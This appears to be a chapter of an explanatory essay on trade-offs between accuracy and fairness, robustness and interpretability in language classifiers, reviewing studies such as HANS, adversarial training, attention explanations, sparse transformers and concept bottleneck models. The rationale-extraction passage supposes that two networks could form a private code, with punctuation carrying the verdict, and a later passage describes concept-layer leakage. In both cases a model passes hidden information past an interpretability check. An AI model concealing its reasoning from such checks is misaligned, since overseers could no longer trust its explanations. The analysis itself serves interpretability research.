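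The second theorem concerns tasks in which a perfect rule exists but the learner has limited data. It states that for any learning method there is some task on which the expected ratio is at least 1/4. But equality is a ratio of 1, which is more than 1/4, so this does not rule out equality. Than also argues that strict fairness can require exponentially more data. The argument uses a threshold c, between 0 and 1, below which errors are too small to count in the ratio, and derives a lower bound on the worst-case error:

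worst-case expected error ≥ c × (1 − p)/4

However, the error on the left doesn't depend on c, which affects only how researchers measure fairness. The bound holds even for c = 1, however much data there is. So it reflects the familiar fact that some patterns are too complicated to learn from any finite sample, whether or not anybody asks for fairness. The practical point that small groups are harder to learn about is surely right, but it doesn't depend on this theorem.

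The third theorem is the most useful for language. It has the same form as the first, but m is now the lowest error on group b that a particular type of model can achieve. A list of weighted words like filter Z gives each word one weight, so if a word is an insult in standard English and a greeting in the dialect, any weight will be wrong for one of the two uses. A model that uses the whole sentence can often distinguish them, and when it does, reducing the error on one group no longer means increasing it on the other.

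The same reasoning applies more widely. If a model can recognize the dialect, its decisions about dialect posts don't restrict its decisions about other posts. With enough data and flexibility, the filter with the highest overall accuracy will then also have the highest accuracy possible in each group. A conflict between overall accuracy and the accuracy of the worst-served group therefore suggests that the model is too simple, the data are too few, or the texts don't reveal which group they come from. (The CivilComments score is an exception, since its groups depend on the correct answer.)

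### When fairness costs accuracy

A fairer model must be less accurate when the definition of fairness rules out the most accurate model possible. Demographic parity does this if the groups' true base rates differ. Equal accuracy does too, if one group's texts would remain harder to judge even with better models and more data. In that second case, it is usually more sensible to aim for the best achievable result for the worst-served group than to require equality.

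Most of the losses of accuracy that researchers have measured in language classifiers are not known to be unavoidable. A team that finds one should first ask people who speak the dialect to relabel a sample of the test posts. If the fairer filter is more accurate on the new labels, the loss was only apparent. If it is still less accurate, the team can collect more dialect posts, try a more flexible model, or train several models and compare them. The loss was avoidable if any of these steps removes it. Otherwise it may be unavoidable, but no experiment can prove this, because a model the team hasn't tried might remove it.

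## Must a more robust model be less accurate?

A model can score well on a test by relying on cues that work in the test data but fail elsewhere. Training and test data usually come from the same collection of texts, so they share its quirks, and a model that relies on those quirks scores higher. Training the model to ignore them may then lower its score, even if it gets better at the task people want done.

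### Word overlap as a shortcut

The best-known example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", but not from "The actor was paid by the judge". Both premises contain every word of the hypothesis and differ from each other only in word order.

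McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models ignored word order and answered "follows" whenever the premise contained all the words of the hypothesis. In MNLI, a standard training set of about 393,000 sentence pairs, they counted 2,158 pairs that support this rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right in 89% of the cases where it applies. A model that got all 261 exceptions wrong would lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on the training data, so ordinary training does very little to make it learn them. About half of the exceptions also have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, and a model could handle those with a second shortcut.

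To test their suspicion, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, but the hypothesis follows only half the time. They trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, which scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS, all four were almost always right when the hypothesis followed. When it didn't, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT was wrong on every pair whose hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise.

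People also found HANS harder than MNLI. Crowdworkers got 76% right, but they did about equally well on both kinds of pair, so they probably weren't using the shortcut. Three linguists averaged 97%.

McCoy and colleagues then retrained the models with 30,000 extra pairs of the kinds found in HANS. All four improved greatly on HANS, but the effect on the original test varied.

| Model | MNLI accuracy before | MNLI accuracy after |
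|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.1% | 84.4% |
| ESIM | 77.3% | 77.6% |
| SPINN | 67.0% | 63.9% |
| Decomposable Attention | 72.4% | 66.0% |

The two stronger models lost no accuracy. Decomposable Attention, which lost the most, ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "the actor paid the judge" from "the judge paid the actor". It could not learn the right rule and could only rely less on the wrong one, which had been useful on MNLI. This can't be the whole explanation, because SPINN uses each sentence's parse tree and also lost accuracy.

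The improvement on HANS may also be narrower than it looks, since the extra pairs followed the same templates as the test. When the researchers left some templates out of the training data, BERT handled several of them correctly. But it got 0% on passive sentences where the hypothesis did follow, probably because the hypothesis didn't follow in most of the passives it had seen, and it had learned to use the passive as a new shortcut.

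### A proof that high accuracy can limit robustness

BERT's result suggests that a good enough model can stop relying on a shortcut without losing accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this isn't always possible, even with unlimited data and any type of model.

In the example, each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One reliable feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. There are also k weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. If k is 900 and η is 0.1, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 54% of the time, but the average of all 900 has the same sign 99.9% of the time. When p is 0.95, a model should therefore rely on the weak features to be as accurate as possible.

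Now suppose that an adversary, someone who wants the model to fail, can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.2 in this case. That is enough to move the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so their average now points to the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, and a change of 0.2 can't reverse its sign. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

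robust accuracy ≤ δ × p/(1 − p)

Robust accuracy here is the share of inputs the model gets right after the adversary has changed them. With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, robust accuracy is at most 0.01 × 19, or 19%.

Counting 1,000 inputs shows where this number comes from. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most 10 mistakes. The reliable feature is wrong on 50 inputs, so the classifier must go against it on at least 40 of them. In other words, when the reliable feature and the weak ones disagree, it sides with the weak ones at least 80% of the time. The adversary then reverses the weak features. On the 950 inputs where the reliable feature is right, the weak ones now contradict it, and the classifier gets at most 20% of these inputs right, which is 190. On the other 50, all the features point to the wrong label, and it gets them wrong. (It could get some of those 50 right by sometimes going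 against all its features at once, but this would use up its 10 permitted mistakes and lower the total.)

The proof requires p to be at least 0.5 and the adversary's changes to be at least 2η. The result matters only for classifiers more accurate than the reliable feature alone. At 95% accuracy, the limit is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the reliable feature reaches it. If the reliable feature were right 99.5% of the time, the formula would give a limit above 100% for a classifier with 99% accuracy, so it would not constrain that classifier.

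Even when making a model more robust does lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs, the loss can be small. For example, one classifier might get 99% of ordinary inputs and 19% of altered inputs right, while another gets 95% of both right. The second is more accurate overall if more than 5% of inputs are altered.

Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar loss in experiments on images. They used adversarial training, which repeatedly finds the small change to each training image that most increases the model's error and trains the model on the changed image. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with changes of up to about 3% of each pixel's range. Accuracy on altered images rose from 0% to 41.9%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.2% to 79.6%.

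### Separated classes and limited data

The theorem depends on the classes overlapping after the adversary's changes, so that the weak features of an input labeled +1 look exactly like those of an input labeled −1. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) asked in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* whether real images overlap in this way. They call a dataset r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. A classifier that picks the class of the nearest example can then be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to changes smaller than r, because a changed input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other.

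Yang and colleagues found that in four image datasets, images from different classes differ by far more than the changes usually used to test robustness, apart from a handful of duplicated or badly labeled images. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the usual change is 0.031. They conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not inherent in image classification.

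Their proof shows that a suitable classifier exists, but not how to train one that also works on new images. Compared with ordinary training, their most robust combination of methods on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy on altered images from 0% to 52.3%, but still lowered accuracy on unaltered ones from 93.8% to 84.7%. On handwritten digits, an easier task, robust training raised accuracy on altered images from 86.0% to 98.7%, while accuracy on unaltered ones stayed at about 99.5%.

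*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) explains how robust training can reduce accuracy even when a perfect model is available and every added example has the correct label. In a simplified version of the argument, a model predicts a × u + b × v, and the correct answer is always u. Training chooses the weights a and b that fit the data with the lowest a² + b². If u and v are zero in all the original examples, it chooses a = b = 0. Adding an example with u = 1, v = 1 and the correct answer, 1, changes the weights to a = b = 0.5.

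The weight on u has improved, but the model now also relies on v, which it had rightly ignored. If u and v vary independently around zero in new data, the average squared error changes from

Var(u) to ¼ Var(u) + ¼ Var(v)

This is an increase whenever the variance of v is more than three times that of u. One more example, with u = 1 and v = 0, would correct both weights and remove the error. In this account, robust training reduces accuracy because there is too little data to determine what the model should do.

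On CIFAR-10, the accuracy lost to robust training shrank as Raghunathan and colleagues used more training images. They also tested robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels extra unlabeled images and a second model is then trained robustly on all the images. Ordinary training gave 95.2% accuracy and adversarial training 87.3%. Robust self-training with 500,000 extra images gave 91.8%, and it was also more robust than adversarial training alone (58.5% against 45.8%). Robust training against small rotations and shifts of the image slightly raised ordinary accuracy, even without extra images.

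In earlier experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, adversarial training helped ordinary accuracy when training images were few, especially for handwritten digits, and hurt it when there were many. Both findings could be right if the loss of accuracy first grows and then shrinks as training data increase. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof of this pattern for a simple model with mild perturbations.

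The argument about separated classes is harder to apply to language, because a tiny edit, such as inserting "not" or swapping "actor" and "judge", can change the correct label. But if we count only edits that preserve the meaning, a careful reader can be both accurate and robust. Raghunathan and colleagues make this point about imperceptible changes to images. So there is no reason in principle to expect accuracy and robustness to conflict for ordinary misspellings and paraphrases, although they may still conflict in a particular model.

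### Removing shortcuts from language models

Early methods for removing shortcuts from language classifiers reduced accuracy. They used a simple model that was given only the suspected shortcut, such as the proportion of shared words. The main model was then trained with less weight on the examples that the simple model could solve. This made the main model depend less on the shortcut, but it also learned less from those examples, even though they were valid examples of the task.

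Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, kept all the examples and instead taught the model to be less confident about the ones a shortcut could solve. They first trained a teacher model in the ordinary way. For each example, let p_j be the probability the teacher gives to answer j, and let β be the probability the simple model gives to the correct answer. The new training target for answer j is

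p_j^(1 − β) / Σ_k p_k^(1 − β)

β is near 0 when the shortcut doesn't help predict the answer and near 1 when the shortcut alone is enough to predict it. As β rises, the target moves from the teacher's own probabilities toward an even split between the answers. Suppose the teacher gives 90% to "follows" and 5% to each of the two other answers. With β = 0.8, the target for "follows" drops to 47%. "Follows" is still the most likely answer, so the model can learn from the example without learning to rely on the shortcut.

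The new method raised BERT's average accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1%, while its accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84.3%. Product-of-experts, an earlier method, raised accuracy on HANS by about as much but lowered it on MNLI by 1.6 points. On a second task, checking claims against evidence, the new method raised accuracy on both the original data and a test without the shortcut.

However, it didn't avoid a loss on Quora Question Pairs, where a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. PAWS, the test without the shortcut, consists of question pairs that share nearly all their words but mostly differ in meaning.

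| Method | Quora, same meaning | Quora, different meaning | PAWS, same meaning | PAWS, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 88.4% | 92.5% | 96.9% | 9.8% |
| Utama and colleagues' method | 85.0% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 19.8% |
| Product-of-experts | 80.8% | 93.5% | 71.0% | 49.9% |

Both methods made BERT better at recognizing PAWS question pairs with different meanings and worse at recognizing those with the same meaning. Utama and colleagues traced the problem to the training data. Word overlap alone was enough to classify almost 80% of the Quora pairs correctly. The simple model was right with more than 80% confidence on 53% of the Quora pairs, compared with 12% of the pairs in MNLI, which left few examples from which a model could learn anything better. When they added 2,500 PAWS pairs to the training data, their method reached 77% on the rest of PAWS, compared with 72%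 for ordinary BERT trained with the same additions.

The losses on Quora are therefore partly due to the test questions, which come from the same source as the training questions. Word overlap works there too, so a model that relies on it less will lose points. Whether this matters depends on the questions the model will be used on. If they resemble the Quora data, removing the shortcut will make the product worse.

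### Accuracy on texts from new sources

People usually want robustness to new texts that nobody designed to expose a weakness. On such texts, the more accurate model is often the more robust one. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) tested more than 100 models from the leaderboard of SQuAD, a benchmark in which models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. They used nearly the same procedure as SQuAD to collect new questions about new Wikipedia passages and texts from three other sources. Scores on the new Wikipedia questions were close to the original scores, so years of competition on one test set had not made the leaderboard misleading. Scores on the other sources were lower.

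| Source of passages | Average drop in F1, models | Average drop in F1, people | Points gained for each point gained on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

The last column shows no trade-off. A model that scored 10 points higher than another on SQuAD typically scored 13.6 points higher on Amazon reviews, so better models' scores dropped less. These models were still far less robust than people, whose scores dropped only 3 points on the same reviews.

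Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a similar regularity across more than 3,000 trained image models. On many datasets, accuracy on familiar data almost exactly predicted accuracy on new data, whatever the type of model, the amount of training data or the length of training. The clearest exception was Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumors in tissue samples, where the new data come from a hospital not included in training. Models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (no better than chance) to 95% accurate on the new one.

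Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked more closely at Camelyon17 and found a trade-off. They retrained the last layer of existing networks for one to ten passes through the data, and also trained sets of models to rely on different features. Within a single network, accuracy on the familiar hospitals and on the new one rose together up to a point. Beyond that point, models that did better on the familiar hospitals did worse on the new one. They also found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets.

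They argue that earlier studies missed the trade-off because of how researchers choose models. When they plotted only the models trained for ten passes and put all the networks on one graph, the trade-off was no longer visible. Many researchers also keep only the version of each model that scores best on familiar data. This discards versions that are more robust but less accurate on that data, so their studies can't find a trade-off even if there is one.

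The cause is the same as with HANS. Suppose that posts in capital letters are usually abusive on a news site but excited on a gaming forum. Relying on capitals will make a toxicity filter more accurate on the news site and less accurate on the forum. Teney and colleagues proved that adding a cue like this to a simple linear model lowers its error on familiar data and raises it on new data, provided the cue's meaning changes enough between them. They expect accuracy and robustness to rise together when the new data differ mildly, and to conflict when the difference is severe.

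Research on language fits this account fairly well. Teney and colleagues point to experiments by Gokhale and colleagues in which more accurate models did worse on three severe tests of natural language inference, but better on milder tests of question answering. *GLUE-X* (2022), which tested models on new data for a range of language tasks, found that accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the new data generally rose together. The relationship was extremely weak for two tasks, including Quora Question Pairs, where Utama and colleagues also had the most trouble.

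Wrong labels can also make accuracy and robustness conflict. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that when some labels in a set of satellite images were incorrect, models with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on new data, the reverse of the usual pattern. The usual pattern returned with correct labels, or when training stopped before the models had memorized the incorrect ones.

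These results don't show that the trade-off is permanent. According to Teney and colleagues, the best methods for Camelyon17 use extra knowledge about the task and beat every model in the experiment on both the familiar hospitals and the new one.

### Misspellings and rewording in large language models

Most of the experiments so far used models trained for one task. Users of large language models, however, type requests in their own words, so robustness to misspellings and rewording matters in everyday use.

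Larger models cope somewhat better with misspellings. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) compares models of different sizes on clean text and on text with a typo rate of 10%. In Google's Gemma family, the small models lost 9.9% of their score and the large ones 3.7%, so a large model that scored 80% on clean text would score about 77% with typos. But models can become more accurate without becoming more robust. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, generally raised scores but didn't seem to reduce the harm from typos.

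However, *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typos and spacing changes reduced accuracy by several points even in the largest models it covers. Paraphrases did much less harm and occasionally improved the scores of models that anyone can download. But another language model wrote the paraphrases, and it may have put the questions into more standard language or a style that suits models especially well. The result therefore isn't strong evidence that models handle all wordings equally well. A hurried customer's paraphrase could have a different effect.

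The wording of a prompt can improve accuracy and robustness together. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) examines 132,000 prompt variations and finds that prompts with higher average performance were also more stable when their style changed. The comparison is between prompts, so it doesn't establish that more accurate models are more stable.

Further training can also improve both accuracy and robustness. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trained 12 models to produce random numbers that follow a given probability distribution. Although every training prompt used the same wording, each trained model did better on its worst rewording than its original version did on its best, and its results varied less from one wording to another. The task is narrow, and the smallest models still had trouble when the request came in a computer data format.

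The evidence on new sources of text is less clear. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests in which accuracy on new data sometimes rose steadily with accuracy on familiar data and sometimes fell before it rose. The pattern depended on the task, the size of the model and the length of training. It is also hard to say what counts as new for today's largest models, because their training data may include similar texts.

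### Which kinds of robustness reduce accuracy

More accurate models are usually more robust to text from ordinary new sources, and larger models also tend to lose less accuracy on misspelled text. Neither kind of robustness seems to require giving up accuracy, but developers still have to test for both because neither is guaranteed.

A model is more likely to lose accuracy when developers stop it from using a shortcut that works in the original test. The loss can be close to zero if the model is capable enough and the training data include enough examples where the shortcut fails. The largest losses come from protecting image classifiers against the worst possible small change to each input. These losses shrink with more data and are unavoidable only if the changes make the classes overlap, as in the theorem by Tsipras and colleagues.

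Whether a loss of accuracy is worth accepting depends on how often the model will receive difficult inputs. In the invented example of the toxicity filters, X classifies 91% of ordinary posts and 74% of misspelled ones correctly, while Z manages 87.2% and 80%. X has higher overall accuracy unless more than about 39% of posts are misspelled. Few websites have that many, so X is the better choice for most owners who care only about overall accuracy, even though Z is more robust.

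## Must an interpretable model be less accurate?

Filter Z, the word list in the invented example, is readable because every word adds its own fixed amount to the score. In real sentences, though, words change one another's meaning. Suppose a filter like Z has to recognize "good" and "not bad" as praise, and "bad" and "not good" as criticism. Let g, b and n be the weights of "good", "bad" and "not", and let t be the limit that a comment must exceed to count as praise. The weights must then satisfy

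g > t and n + b > t

b ≤ t and n + g ≤ t

Adding the first line gives g + n + b > 2t, and adding the second gives g + n + b ≤ 2t. These can't both be true, so any such list gets at least one of the four comments wrong. Giving "not bad" its own entry would help, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words has 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and words that affect each other may be a whole sentence apart.

Neural networks handle these combinations by mixing information about all the words into long lists of numbers, which nobody can read directly. The flexibility that lets a model fit language also makes it hard to understand, which is the usual reason for expecting a trade-off. But this doesn't show that a trade-off is unavoidable because, as with fairness, ruling out some models doesn't have to raise the lowest achievable error.

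### Rudin's argument and the Rashomon set

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known critic of the idea that interpretable models must be less accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that people should design interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. An explanation that doesn't match the black box on every input is sometimes wrong, and one that does match could replace the black box.

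One of her examples is a list of three rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offenses, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which can draw on more than a hundred pieces of information.

Rudin's explanation for results like this involves the Rashomon set, whose name comes from a film in which witnesses describe the same crime in different ways. Let L(h) be the error of model h, L* the lowest error of any model in a class H, and ε a difference too small to matter. The Rashomon set is then

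R(ε) = {h in H : L(h) ≤ L* + ε}

One argument is that when the data allow many models of nearly equal accuracy, at least one is often simple enough for people to understand. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) says that researchers can now find this set of models, so there is "often no excuse" for using a black box for many high-stakes decisions.

However, the argument needs the set to be varied as well as large. Renumbering the internal units of a neural network produces a technically different model with exactly the same outputs. A large network has a vast number of such copies, and none is easier to read than the original.

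The answer probably depends on the task. Much of what happens to a defendant over two years is chance, so even the best model for predicting rearrests makes many mistakes, and a short list of rules can be almost as accurate. The columns of the data, such as age and number of previous offenses, also already mean something before anyone trains a model. Text differs in both respects. Readers can usually tell what a comment means, so a flexible model can be nearly perfect and far more accurate than a simple one. A single word is also much less dependable evidence than a person's age.

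A 2019 post on Adrian Colyer's blog summarizing Rudin's paper suggests training a deep network first and looking for a readable model only if the network does well. This is a sensible way to save time, but the network's success doesn't establish that a readable model exists. For example, a tiny network can perfectly sort the four comments about "good" and "bad", which no list of single-word weights can do.

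Rudin's paper describes applications in criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision. With nine others, she also co-wrote a more recent paper, *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026). They still prefer interpretable models where feasible, but concede that many modern models, including large language models, have no known interpretable design.

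### Rationale extraction

One way to make a text classifier more readable is to restrict what it reads. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced a popular version of this in 2016, with two networks. The selector reads the whole text and gives each of its n words a score. It keeps the k words with the highest scores and blanks out the rest. The predictor receives only the k words and gives the verdict:

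verdict = predictor(z₁x₁, z₂x₂, …, zₙxₙ), with z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ = k

Here xᵢ is a word and zᵢ is 1 if the selector keeps it and 0 if it doesn't.

Researchers train the selector and predictor together to reduce the predictor's errors, so nobody has to mark the important words in advance. But the selector must either keep or drop each word, so a slight change in its scores usually leaves the selection unchanged and provides no gradient for ordinary training. Researchers therefore either sample different selections and reinforce those that lead to correct predictions, or let words through partially during training.

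This design guarantees that the predictor uses only the selected words, because it never receives the others. Changing a discarded word therefore can't change the prediction unless it also changes which words are selected.

The guarantee can reduce accuracy. If k is 1 and the selector picks "idiot" from both "What an idiot" and "I would never call you an idiot", the predictor receives the same input for each post and must give the same verdict. With k at 2, it could also receive "never" and tell the posts apart. Raising k recovers accuracy, but at k = n the rationale is the whole post and explains nothing. The loss of accuracy should be small for tasks such as identifying a topic, where a few words are usually enough, and larger for detecting sarcasm, where the evidence may be spread over a paragraph.

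We also don't know why the selector, a neural network that reads the whole text, chose those words. Editing a discarded word can still change the prediction by changing the selection. The predictor is a second black box, so we know which words it used but not how it used them.

The two networks can even develop a code. Because training rewards only correct verdicts, the selector might classify each post itself, then pass on a comma if the post is harmless and a full stop if it is toxic. The guarantee would still hold, because the predictor used only the punctuation mark. Shortening the rationale doesn't prevent this, since one mark is enough.

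### The dispute over attention

Explanations added after training don't reduce a model's accuracy because, as Lipton pointed out, they don't change the model. But they can lead people to believe something false about it.

An attention layer gives each word i a weight αᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on the weighted sum α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ, where vᵢ is a list of numbers representing the word. Attention seemed to explain a model's output without making it less accurate, because the weights looked like a ranking of the words by importance.

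Jain and Wallace challenged this reading in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They found that attention weights often agreed only weakly with other measures of importance, and that they could often substitute very different weights with little change in the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that weights changed by hand, one text at a time, don't belong to any model that training would produce. They also argued that a decision can have more than one valid explanation. When they trained whole models to imitate the original outputs with different attention, the new weights were less useful than the originals for guiding a simpler model.

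The dispute points to a difficulty with the Rashomon argument. If many models are equally accurate, one of them may be readable, but the same accuracy is also compatible with many different explanations of which words mattered. Moshkovitz and colleagues attribute the length of the dispute to an unclear question. Tests of faithfulness check different things, so a method can pass one and fail another. Also, in the later layers of a deep network, vᵢ already contains information from other words, so a high weight at the position of "idiot" isn't necessarily a high weight on the word itself.

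### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation might also be hard for people to accept. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (Lu and Ma, 2024) compared six methods of ranking words on three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, recognizing what a user wants, and labeling the topic of newsgroup posts. Shapley values, a method from game theory, were the most faithful overall. A word's Shapley value is its average contribution when words are added to the text one at a time, over every possible order. LIME changes the text in many small ways and fits a simple model to the results. The other methods used either attention weights or gradients. Gradients measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the numbers representing each word.

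The table compares five kinds of explanation on the newsgroup posts by comprehensiveness, measured here as how much the model's confidence drops when the top-ranked words are removed. Higher is better.

| Explanation | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| LIME | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Words chosen by GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Attention weights | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.22 |

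GPT-4 was given only the text and its label, yet its guesses about which words mattered were more faithful than the attention weights. Shapley values and LIME had an advantage, though, because they find important words by altering the text, and the test also works by altering the text. Shapley values also take a lot of computation. An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of the words, which means 128 runs for seven words and about 17 million for 24.

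To measure plausibility, Lu and Ma used GPT-4 in place of human experts, after checking that its word rankings agreed fairly well with those of one NLP researcher. The six methods' full rankings correlated only weakly with GPT-4's. But on the two tasks with short texts, more than 60% of the top four words from Shapley values and LIME were also in GPT-4's top four. Lu and Ma conclude that an explanation can be both faithful and plausible.

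The evidence for this is weaker than it seems. The short texts averaged seven to nine words, so four words picked at random would match about half of GPT-4's four. The models also did well on these tasks, presumably because they relied on much the same words as a person would.

The conflict appears when a model doesn't reason as people do. BERT, for example, answered "follows" whenever two sentences shared their words. A faithful explanation would show that word order played no part in the answer. No reader would accept that as a reason, but the developers needed to know it.

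### Language models with few connections

A more ambitious approach is to build language models whose inner workings people can follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by training small models on Python code and forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

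They then set 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they froze as many parts of the model as they could at their average values while keeping the error below a fixed limit. The remaining active parts formed a circuit, and they measured interpretability by counting its connections. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

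The quotation mark circuit needs only nine connections. One unit detects that a string has opened, another records whether the mark was single or double, and an attention component copies the type to the end of the string. A second circuit counts nested brackets by averaging over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average, and they used long lists to make the model close nested brackets wrongly. This successful prediction is much better evidence that they understood the circuit than a convincing diagram would be. Long lists also caused the error in dense models of similar ability.

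Gao and colleagues measured the trade-off directly. When they made a model of fixed total size sparser, its circuits became smaller and easier to interpret, but its predictions got worse. When they made the model wider and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, its circuits shrank and its predictions improved. Interpretability and capability therefore trade off at a given model size, but a larger model can improve both.

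A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as a dense model of the same ability, so a team with a fixed budget loses a lot of accuracy by choosing one. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems, and they are also trying to use them as translations of existing dense models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that a year later it was still difficult to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. But *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can say what a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights mean individually, which isn't true of dense models.

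Another option is to keep the connections but let only a few units be active at once. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories, with 8,192 units in the main part of each layer and only eight active for any word. They scored its readability by having a language model describe a unit from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to guess which other texts would activate it. The guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same prediction error and 50% by chance.

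The sparse model had to be wider, with eight times as many units as the dense model. Among the sparse models, cutting the active units from 64 to 8 raised the error by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times wider offset this increase. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that large language models might therefore become interpretable without getting worse, but this extrapolates a long way from results on children's stories.

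### Language models with named concepts

Concept bottleneck models score their input on a set of concepts that people can understand, such as "overpriced", and base their output on a weighted sum of the scores. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built such models for language in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. ChatGPT proposed concepts for each category, and a second model scored how well every training text matched each concept. Correcting these scores brought the accuracy close to that of RoBERTa, an ordinary language model trained for the same tasks.

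| Dataset | Concept model | With corrected scores | Ordinary RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| AG News (news topics) | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

The correction uses the right answer for each training text to zero the score of every concept that belongs to another category. A negative review that praises the food would get a zero for "amazing flavors". The concept scores then partly represent the category itself, which helps accuracy but makes the concept names less reliable. The names still kept some of their meaning. In one review that praised the lobster but complained about the price, the trained model still detected the flavors, and its prediction became positive when the researchers switched off "overpriced".

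A related problem is leakage, which *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines as the concept layer passing on information about the answer that the concept labels don't contain. Leakage is another form of the selector's private code. One test replaces a model's concept scores with the correct ones, which should raise accuracy. In experiments on images, it did so for three methods but sharply lowered the accuracy of a fourth, so the fourth must have relied on something besides the concepts. High accuracy in a concept model can therefore be a sign of leakage.

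Generating text is harder than classifying it, because no short list of concepts covers everything a sentence might express. When Sun and colleagues adapted Llama 3, an open language model, they added a layer of unnamed units beside the concepts. For news, the only named concepts were four topics, so nearly everything else about a sentence had to pass through the unnamed units. Another model rated the resulting text less natural than the ordinary model's on three of the four datasets. On Yelp, the adapted model's text had a perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is, of 13.0, compared with 6.6 for the ordinary model's. Sun and colleagues consider this difference minor, since garbled text can score around 500.

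### Results at larger scale

The largest of these attempts is Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, gave it more than 33,000 named concepts and about three times as many unnamed ones, which it learned without labels. The score for each possible next word is an exact sum:

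score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The residual is whatever the concepts fail to capture.

Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, released between 2023 and early 2025, used 2 to 16 times as much computing and averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Steerling beat two of them and trailed the other four by 8 to 16 points. None of the six is Steerling without concepts, so these figures don't measure how much interpretability lowered its accuracy.

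Madsen and colleagues do compare matched smaller models trained with and without concepts. They conclude that concepts reduce performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. This is encouraging, but the effect of interpretability is hard to isolate because the concept layer makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and 4% in Steerling. The small concept models therefore start with a disadvantage that shrinks with size, whether or not the effect of interpretability itself changes.

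The clearest sign of a trade-off is the residual, which lets predictions bypass the concepts. Guide Labs kept it because removing it reduced capability too much in the company's tests. The company reports that concepts account for 88% of the final model's scores. That figure includes the unnamed concepts and does not measure how much a person could understand.

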